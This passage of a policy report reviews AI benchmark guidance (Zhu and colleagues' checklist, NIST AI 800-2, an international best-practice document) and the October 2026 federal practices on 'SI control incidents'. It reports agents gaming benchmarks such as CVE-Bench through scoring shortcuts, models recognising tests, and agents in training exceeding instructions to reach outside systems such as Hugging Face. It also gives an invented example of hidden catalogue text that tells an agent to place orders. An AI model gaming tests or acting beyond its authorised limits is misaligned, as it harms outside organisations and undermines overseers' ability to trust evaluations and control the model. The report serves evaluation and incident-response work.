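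To write the checklist, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won academic awards. They also drew on reported faults, software testing methods and their own experience of building benchmarks. The checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Its items include whether the agent is fully isolated from the correct answers and whether the benchmark's makers have a program that solves every task, which would show that the tasks are possible. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and none met every reporting criterion.

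They also used it to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. In one kind of attack, an intruder makes a database pause and works out its contents from the length of the delay. CVE-Bench counted the attack as a success if the command SLEEP appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by adding the command anywhere, even where the database would never run it. This inflated scores by 32.5 per cent. Another task required agents to trick a website into contacting a forbidden server. Agents passed suspiciously often in trial runs because they could contact the server themselves. Blocking this shortcut lowered their success rate by 10 per cent. Zhu and colleagues report that the repairs reduced overestimation of performance by 33 percentage points overall, and say that cybersecurity experts confirmed this.

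These are large corrections, but they come from one benchmark and from the people who wrote the checklist. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the checklist with an equally careful review by experts who lacked it. Many items also require expertise, since a tester who reads that a benchmark should cover "potential edge cases" still has to think of them.

### NIST's nine practices

In January 2026 NIST's centre for frontier AI, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a draft of NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, buy or independently test AI systems. The draft covers only automatically scored benchmarks and sets out nine practices in three stages.

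| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | Define what the test is for (1.1); choose benchmarks that fit (1.2) |
| 2. Running the test | Design the protocol (2.1); write the code (2.2); run the test and track results (2.3); find and fix faults (2.4) |
| 3. Reporting | Analyse the results statistically (3.1); share details and data (3.2); qualify the claims (3.3) |

Suppose an airline wants an AI agent to handle refunds. Under Practice 1.1, its engineers write down how they will use the test result and which ability they want to measure, such as following refund rules. They then record whether a benchmark such as τ-bench measures that ability directly or only something related to it. If they also read through the tasks, they might notice how many an agent could pass by doing nothing.

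The protocol is the full set of procedures for running a test, including the wording of prompts, the number of attempts and the tools available. The draft gives four principles for designing one: results should be comparable between models, conditions should resemble real use, costs should be controlled, and testers may need to improve the set-up until the model performs at its best. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that CAISI considers the choice about internet access particularly important, because a model may look up the answers. CAISI had found agents cheating in its own tests and, according to NIST, advised other testers to read transcripts of what the agent did, close loopholes in the tasks and state the rules clearly in the prompt.

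The airline's engineers should report a margin of error and claim no more than the test showed. For example, they could write that the agent "completed 62 per cent of τ-bench's airline tasks", but not that it "can handle most of our customers".

The draft also labels some practices "emerging", including measuring a system's worst behaviour and publishing transcripts. NIST asked readers which other practices were emerging and which were established. Readers can take the label as a warning that a practice is new, but it is not a grade of the evidence like one a medical panel would give. CSET's merged framework included no comparable warning.

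### One finding, from report to guidance

Testers usually report a single accuracy figure, which readers can interpret in two ways. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the benchmark's makers could have included.

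In an invented example, a model answers each of 100 questions ten times. It always gets 60 right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time, so its score is 70 per cent. The score is the same for both kinds of accuracy, but their margins of error differ.

| What the tester wants to know | Estimate | 95% margin of error | What reduces the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 100 questions | 70% | ±1.4 points | More attempts at each question |
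| Accuracy on similar questions in general | 70% | ±8 points | More questions |

The margin for the fixed set reflects only the variation in the model's answers to 20 of the questions. The margin for similar questions in general is larger because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder. If the model answered each question 100 times instead of ten, the smaller margin would fall to ±0.4 points and the larger one would hardly change. Using 400 questions instead of 100 would halve the larger margin.

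This can change which model looks better. Suppose a second model always gets right 15 questions that the original always misses, always misses 10 that the original always gets right, and otherwise performs the same. It scores 75 per cent, which puts it 5 points ahead. On these 100 questions, that lead is accurate to give or take 2 points, so the second model is clearly better. On similar questions in general, it is give or take 10 points, so the original could easily be better.

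Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three common benchmarks. NIST's *New Report* says that on one, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The simplest formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gives a valid margin for generalised accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also recommend generalised linear mixed models, a technique long used in other fields, which estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability together. This usually narrows the margin but requires more assumptions.

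The difficulty ratings GPQA-Diamond's writers gave their questions were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models. The writers may have misjudged the questions, or different questions may be hard for people and for AI models. If the second explanation is right, it is a further reason to doubt the safety-case template's advice to start with the easiest attacks.

Practice 3.1 of NIST's draft guidance keeps the central distinction between two sources of variation: a model may answer the same question differently each time, and the benchmark could have contained different questions. Smith reports that the draft also calls for confidence intervals or standard errors. NIST published the draft only about three weeks before the statistical report.

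A later document, published in July 2026 by an international network of AI institutes, is less specific. It advises testers to report "appropriate uncertainty quantification", such as standard errors or confidence intervals, but does not specify which kind of accuracy the figure should describe. A company could follow this advice and report the five-point lead with either margin of error. If it chose the smaller one, many readers would conclude that its model was better in general.

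### What commenters wanted changed

Researchers at Princeton objected that NIST's draft concentrates on how often a model succeeds and gives too little weight to whether it succeeds reliably. Suppose two agents each complete 70 per cent of their tasks. One always completes the same 70 per cent and fails the rest, so its owner can give the failing tasks to a person. The other has a 70 per cent chance on every task, so it would complete a given task five times in a row only about 17 per cent of the time, and its owner cannot safely leave it unsupervised on any of them.

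In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the researchers divide reliability into four parts:

- Consistency means that the agent behaves the same way each time under the same conditions.
- Robustness means that it copes with rewording, changed data and technical faults.
- Predictability means that it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- Safety means that its failures do little harm.

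They had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They also found that wrong answer keys in τ-bench distorted their measure of predictability, because an agent that confidently gave the right answer looked overconfident when the key was wrong. They wanted NIST to make reliability a standard objective and repeated runs a basic requirement, rather than a setting that testers adjust to save money.

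The distinction is convincing, and Keller and colleagues found a similar one in their own data. Their models averaged about 83 per cent on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is valid, but answered any given table question more consistently. But the Princeton researchers acknowledge that their results are preliminary and come from few benchmarks. Running every task five times also costs roughly five times as much, which a small testing organisation may be unable to afford. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), published in November, describes a statistical method that used five attempts per task to approximate results from 80. If it works as well elsewhere, testers could learn more about reliability with fewer repetitions, but it came too late for anyone drafting guidance in January.

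Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups objected more broadly to what the draft asks testers to measure. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which led the group according to EPIC (2026), had applied the guidance to its own test. It asked several language models to recommend homes to buyers and looked for racial bias and steering, the practice of directing people to particular neighbourhoods because of their race. The groups conclude in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026) that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when testers choose what to measure. A team could follow every later practice carefully and never check for discrimination.

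They asked NIST to add tests for discrimination to Practice 1.1 wherever a system affects matters such as housing, loans or jobs. They also wanted new benchmarks for these fields, monitoring after release, and advice on what to do when a test reveals harm. Another request was that testers not rely on automatic scoring alone. When people checked the raw data from their housing test, they found invented facts and faulty prompts that the scoring had missed.

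A single sentence telling testers to consider discrimination would not have made NIST's draft much longer. NIST could reply that a general guide to benchmarks cannot list every harm in every industry, and that voluntary guidance cannot "require" anything, although the letter uses that word repeatedly. Politics may have been a larger obstacle, since the White House had already told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework.

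NIST does not appear to have answered either group. It said it did not plan to publish the comments, which were due by 31 March 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by late 2026, so outsiders cannot yet tell which objections NIST accepted.

### The international version

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. In December 2025, members and outside experts discussed automated testing at a meeting CAISI hosted in San Diego. According to NIST (2026), the preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, including the draft guidance.

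*Best Practice*, the July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also draws on NIST's draft guidance. It takes comparability, realistic conditions and cost control from the draft, follows a similar order of steps, and repeatedly refers readers to the draft for details. It is narrower than NIST's guidance because the Network wrote it for independent testers who use existing benchmarks.

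Its advice on construct validity is that testers should define the ability they want to measure, note what they have left out, and explain how the tasks relate to real use. They should also ask whether software can grade the answers without changing what the test measures. The Network warns that automation favours abilities that are easy for a machine to score.

The main addition is on capability elicitation, which means adjusting the test until a model shows what it can do. A model may fail because of a confusing prompt, too little computing time or a refusal to answer. But a tester who keeps adjusting the prompt to raise the score may end up with one that works only on those questions. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent for improving the set-up, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final result,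 which testers should not look at beforehand. It also recommends recording the settings that were tried and rejected.

This advice is sound, but it makes the result much less precise when the benchmark is small. The invented hacking test in the discussion of safety cases had 50 tasks, which might leave 12 for the final result. If the model solved three of them, its true success rate could be between about 9 and 53 per cent. That range is too wide to show that the model is less capable than an apprentice who solves 40 per cent. The Network notes that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more, but it does not set a minimum for the final set.

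The document excludes the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. It also excludes six kinds of testing.

| Excluded kind of test | What it can show | Where the Network sends readers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of safeguards, or "red-teaming" | Whether people can get around a model's protections | No specific guide |
| Tests of agents | What a model does with tools over many steps | NIST's draft, METR, the Princeton team, Zhu and colleagues |
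| Expert assessment | Whether a model can do specialised work to a professional standard | No specific guide |
| Propensity tests | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way | No specific guide |
| Human uplift studies | Whether people do a task better with the model than without it | RAND's suggestions for rigorous evaluations |
| Open-world evaluations | An emerging field outside fixed benchmarks | A 2026 paper by Kapoor and colleagues |

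The choice is reasonable for organisations just starting to test models, because automated question-and-answer tests are cheap and easy to repeat. But the excluded tests cover much of what a government would want to know about safety. A multiple-choice test can show whether a model knows facts about viruses, but finding out whether the model helps a novice do laboratory work requires an uplift study, and finding out whether an agent would attack a computer network without being asked requires a propensity test. Readers who need those tests have to assemble their own guidance from research papers, or go without guidance where the Network names no papers.

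The Network also had no firm guidance on some problems within its scope. Models may behave differently when a prompt suggests they are being tested. Testers can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized the test, but the absence of such signs does not prove that it was unaware. The Network describes measuring this unstated awareness as an open research problem. The EU, a Network member, already requires signatories of its code to run tests with external validity, which such awareness would undermine.

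STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in August 2025, is a standard for how developers report tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and supplied a three-page template and examples of good reporting. The standard is meant to help developers explain their results and help outsiders judge whether a system card contains enough detail to assess the tests. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* offers broader principles for all kinds of evaluators. Neither document can make a badly designed test informative, but a full report makes the bad design easier to spot.

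### Whether guidance can keep up

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer help distinguish the best models. It can also become useless because models have seen the questions during training. In 2024, OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked version of an older benchmark. By July 2025, Zhu and colleagues were citing faults in it. In February 2026, about a month after NIST published its draft, OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, The Decoder reported. Guidance recommending this benchmark would have been out of date before NIST had finished collecting comments.

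NIST and the Network mostly avoid this problem by describing how to choose and run a test instead of prescribing particular tests. Much of that advice should last, because testers will still need to hold back some questions for the final result, and the distinction between benchmark and generalised accuracy applies to any model. Running an agent that does nothing is also likely to remain a good way to check a scoring system.

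The advice about how models behave is likely to go out of date sooner. A tester in 2023 had little reason to worry that a chatbot would rewrite the tests or recognise that it was being tested. CAISI described the science as developing rapidly and promised updates, but its draft has apparently stayed a draft for most of a year. Zhu and colleagues set up a website so that they could revise their checklist without a formal process, which is quicker but leaves the upkeep to a research group that may move on to other work.

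Testers also need to know when a result is out of date. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) pointed out that the draft treats testing as a single event and does not cover how often to repeat it or which changes to a model should trigger a new test. An insurer or a regulator could therefore rely on a carefully qualified result for a model that its developer has since updated.

In August 2026 NIST released another draft on testing, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes a four-stage method that organisations can use to assemble assessments for their own needs. It has also begun running its own tests on data that developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme was to start in the summer of 2026 with a limited number of models and tasks, then expand in stages. Hidden questions should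 stay useful for longer because developers cannot train on them. But outsiders cannot inspect them, and Zhu and colleagues found many of the faults they identified by examining benchmarks whose code and tasks were public.

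## Ten practices written after AI agents exceeded their instructions

Testing an AI agent can affect organisations that have nothing to do with the test. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that agents they were training or testing had reached outside systems without authorisation. In October, about three months after the first disclosures, three US government agencies published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. The EU's code of practice and its first AI standard both took much longer.

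### From the workshop to the document

NIST was working on AI incident management before the incidents. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to build AI into "existing incident response doctrine". Raunak and Cihon (2026) quoted that passage in *AI Incident Management* when they opened NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026. More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). NIST's agenda had one session on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction. One panellist came from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked two months later.

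*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the disclosures began in July and eventually involved OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. In August OpenAI and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the Hugging Face attack. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), a commentary by an executive at the security vendor Mitiga, counts roughly 30 incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta by October.

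The three agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, issued the ten practices on 16 October 2026 under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The NSA (National Security Agency) is an intelligence agency that also protects sensitive government networks. CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) helps civilian agencies and companies defend theirs. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the government's new name for AI and does not imply that a system is more capable than people. ExecutiveGov reports that an executive order directed agencies to use the term.

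The agencies got feedback from members of a task group in NIST's AI consortium and drew on the NIST centre's experience testing advanced models. They apparently did not publish a draft for comment, although NIST had done so twice for its risk framework. This was quicker, but it gave organisations outside the consortium less chance to object.

NIST published IR 8621, its report on the May workshop, on 2 November, more than two weeks after the practices came out. According to MeriTalk, the plans in the report include a separate document of voluntary principles for agents that take unintended actions during training and evaluation. That document is apparently the practices, so the agencies seem to have finished them before NIST finished writing up the discussion behind them.

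### What the agencies borrowed and what they added

The agencies also saved time by using a structure that security teams already knew. SP 800-61r3, NIST's 2025 guide to handling computer-security incidents, arranges its advice under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The October document combines the first three into a single stage called Prepare, keeps the other three, and makes reporting a separate stage, whereas the Framework includes it in Respond.

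| Stage | Practices | What differs from ordinary computer security |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | The system under test may itself look for gaps in the controls |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors | The monitor may be another AI system |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence; 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | The evidence includes the model and a record of its reasoning |
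| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Further training could reinforce the behaviour |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly | Reports should explain what the agent did and why |

Each practice is divided into shorter steps, many of them marked with codes that refer to entries in the Cybersecurity Framework. A security team can use the codes to find measures it already has. Of the ten steps in Practice 1, eight have such a code and one cites SP 800-61r3. The only step without a reference is to give the agent clear instructions about the scope and limits of its task. Older guides had no reason to include this step because they dealt with intruders, who don't take instructions from a system's owner.

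The advice on recovery also has no close counterpart in ordinary security work. A company can restore a hacked server from a clean copy and carry on. If an agent breaks its limits during training, however, continuing the training could make the behaviour more common or teach the agent to hide it. According to the National Law Review's summary of Practice 7, companies should design their recovery procedures to avoid both outcomes.

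Practice 4 mostly corrects what companies were doing rather than codifying it. According to Johnson, Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, because there was too much data for people to read. The agencies warn against depending on AI systems alone. The document also recommends outside auditors and says a company should start or resume a training run only when its senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

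The agencies wrote the practices as plain commands, such as "Notify Government", without using "shall" or "should" to rank them. They also do not appear to have graded the evidence for each practice.

### What counts as a control incident

The practices depend on a new term, the "SI control incident". In such an incident, one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that break limits the operator has set to define the task or keep people in charge. The limits can be implicit, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

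An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. Attackers can direct an agent through prompt injection (planting instructions in text the agent reads) or a backdoor (a secretly built-in response to a particular signal). NIST, NSA and CISA treat the resulting actions as instructed, so these actions do not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

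This exclusion makes sense because the remedies differ. If an attacker caused the action, responders have to find out how the attacker got in and keep them out, which existing guides cover. If no attacker was involved, the cause lies in the model, its instructions or the controls around it, and the developer may have to change how it trains the model. The agencies explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to.

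The document also defines a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose a company is testing an agent that will buy supplies for hospitals, and the agent is allowed to compare prices but not place orders during the test.

| Invented event | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders 10,000 pairs of gloves from a real supplier | Control incident | Nobody told it to order anything, and it broke the company's limit |
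| A supplier hides text in its catalogue telling AI agents to order 10,000 pairs of gloves, and the agent does | Not a control incident | An attacker directed the action |
| An engineer discovers that the agent could have placed orders all week because someone left a payment account connected, but it placed none | Near-miss | The agent broke no limit but could easily have done so |

A definition limited to hacking would miss the first event, because the agent has not broken into anything. The agencies explicitly mention unauthorised financial transactions, but they do not say how large an order must be to count as "significant". For now, they leave each company to set its own criteria and severity scores, much as NIST leaves companies to set their own risk tolerance.

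The second event costs the company as much as the first. When the gloves arrive, its staff will not know which has happened, so they have to start responding before they can classify the event. Mixed cases are even harder to classify. If the hidden text asked for one box and the agent ordered 10,000 pairs, an attacker caused part of the order and the agent added the rest.

Recording the third event as a near-miss lets the company fix the fault before any agent exploits it, and lets other companies check for the same mistake. The category could become unmanageable, though, if an agent tries a blocked purchase 500 times a day and the company logs each attempt as a near-miss. A company with narrow criteria for near-misses will also report fewer of them and look safer than one with broad criteria.

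The definition also works badly when the operator is mistaken. Suppose the company wrongly tells the agent that the catalogue is a simulation and has it practise placing orders. Suppliers receive real orders, but the agent has done what it was told, so on a literal reading there is no control incident. In Anthropic's incidents, according to TechRadar, testers had likewise told the models that they were in an offline simulation. The agencies may have meant to include such cases, since they mention agents exploiting human error as one kind of control incident.

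*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had earlier defined loss of control more narrowly, as a failure of human oversight that leads to unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Under the October definition, breaking a single limit can count as loss of control, so companies have many more events to learn from before anything catastrophic happens.

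### The organisations on the receiving end

The Mitiga executive mainly objects that the document addresses the companies whose agents cause incidents and neglects the organisations those agents reach. By the executive's count, about half of the incidents affected an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The commentary proposes ten practices of its own for companies that use agents or might be affected by someone else's.

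Two of the practices from NIST, NSA and CISA address these organisations. Under Practice 8, developers should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target, and Practice 2 includes a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. But the document covers only what the developer should do for an affected company, and developers can be slow. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one incident and that Google took about four months to confirm another. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so they may lose the evidence before they learn they need it.

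Mitiga sells security to organisations like these, so its executive has a commercial interest in the complaint, but the dates support it. The agencies' best defence is that the two groups need different documents, since a hospital has little use for advice on training models. Some advice for defenders had appeared by 3 December, when *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on new CISA guidance for defending against AI-driven attacks.

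### Old advice and a borrowed structure

A reader could also object that little in the document is new. One step gives companies the familiar advice to "abide by good engineering practices". Others had already connected AI failures with ordinary incident response. IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* found that the voluntary commitments AI companies made in July 2023 left gaps in monitoring and incident response. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan* took its five phases from an earlier edition of SP 800-61. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, presented its own 2024 guidebook at the May workshop.

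Old advice can still be useful if people are not following it. Cybersecurity experts told Johnson's publication, CyberScoop, that the test environments used over the summer had lacked both adequate technical controls and outside monitoring. Such advice can work as a reminder, like the antibiotics item on the surgical checklist. The October practices also provide a time for that reminder, since leaders are supposed to review the risks before a run begins.

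Borrowing a structure is also practical, because security staff already know the stages, have people assigned to them and can rehearse them together. Drafters who invent a new sequence have to teach it to everyone first, and are more likely to leave something out. Even the Mitiga executive praised the agencies for building on frameworks that security teams have used for years. Long use shows that organisations can work with a framework, though not that it reduces harm.

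The structure may not suit the new problem. IR 8621 warns that traditional response life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI. According to ExecutiveGov's account of the workshop, isolating one computer might not stop an agent that is using several online services at once, and a model can respond differently the second time, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) makes a similar criticism of frameworks such as SP 800-61. It adds that an organisation may shut down more systems than necessary if it cannot tell how far an incident has spread.

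These criticisms apply more to the methods within each stage than to the order of the stages. People still have to notice an incident before they can respond to it, whether a person or an AI agent caused it. The agencies seem to have been right to keep the headings, as long as they revise the steps under them as they learn more. According to the document, new technical solutions will probably keep changing the details.

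### Incidents as a source of guidance

Because the October practices respond to incidents that had just happened, they were easier to justify and more specific than much of the other guidance for AI developers, which anticipates harms that have rarely happened. But guidance drawn from incidents can reflect only the incidents that somebody noticed. The Mitiga executive counted more than 80 incidents, compared with roughly 30 disclosed, and Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands. One of Anthropic's incidents went undetected for 72 days.

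Incident records also leave out the tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose 27 of 30 incidents happened in tests without independent monitoring, and 900 of 1,000 uneventful tests lacked it too. The proportion is 90 per cent in both groups, so these figures would give no reason to think that monitoring prevented incidents, even though the incident records alone would look like strong evidence for it. Monitoring might still have limited the damage, but establishing that would take other data.

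Better reporting would help with both problems. Under the practices, companies should voluntarily share information about control incidents and near-misses with NIST's centre and the NSA's, and explain the agent's behaviour as well as list the systems it reached. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the workshop, distinguishes this continuing exchange, meant for collective learning, from a formal report to a government body.

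Reports are also easier to compare if they contain the same details. A planned international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, would specify what a report on an AI incident should include. According to workshop slides published by NIST, the standard's drafters have examined existing schemes for software vulnerabilities, medical devices and unsafe consumer products. They will first need some agreement on categories. At the workshop, McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, distinguished between accidents, security incidents and misuse. He added that misuse becomes a security incident when the model was supposed to refuse the request.

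### How a voluntary practice can become a legal standard

The document states that it is voluntary and is not legal guidance. The lawyer Frances Green argues in the National Law Review that it will probably become a benchmark for reasonable conduct anyway. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. If an agent damaged a company's systems, the company's lawyers could point out that three federal agencies had recommended the ten practices and ask why the agent's developer had not followed them. A court can consider published practices without new legislation, whereas a legislature has to create a statutory defence for following NIST guidance, as Texas did.

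Green also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and requests for evidence in lawsuits. Her prediction is plausible, but it is the view of one lawyer, who serves on a task force of NIST's AI consortium. A developer could reply that the practices were new, that experts had not tested them and that some apply only "where possible". No court seems to have ruled on the question yet.

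Legal pressure could make companies more careful about following the practices but less willing to share what they learn. A detailed log of near-misses helps engineers, but someone suing the company could use it as evidence that the company knew about a danger. Green notes that the document does not address legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. She advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. She also warns that keeping the recommended records may conflict with privacy rules and companies' policies on deleting data.

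Aviation has partly solved this problem. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The October practices encourage voluntary reports but do not appear to offer companies similar protection.

### Uptake by December 2026

Seven weeks after publication, no AI company appeared to have announced that it was following the practices. Companies may still have been using them, since changes to internal security are rarely public. Even visible changes would be hard to attribute to the document. For example, OpenAI's rules on safety cases came out 18 days before the practices, and its November agreements with outside evaluators followed a promise it had made in September.

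NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, the guide that served as the template. MeriTalk reports that the new version may have a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also wants to set up a community where organisations can exchange lessons and rehearse incidents. It has set no deadlines for the revision or the community.

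Congress could make some reporting compulsory. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a Senate bill that would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report a security incident. Another bill, introduced by Senator Edward Markey in September, would create a five-member board to investigate major incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. The board could give future drafters accounts of incidents that weren't written by the companies involved, though it would have no power to regulate.
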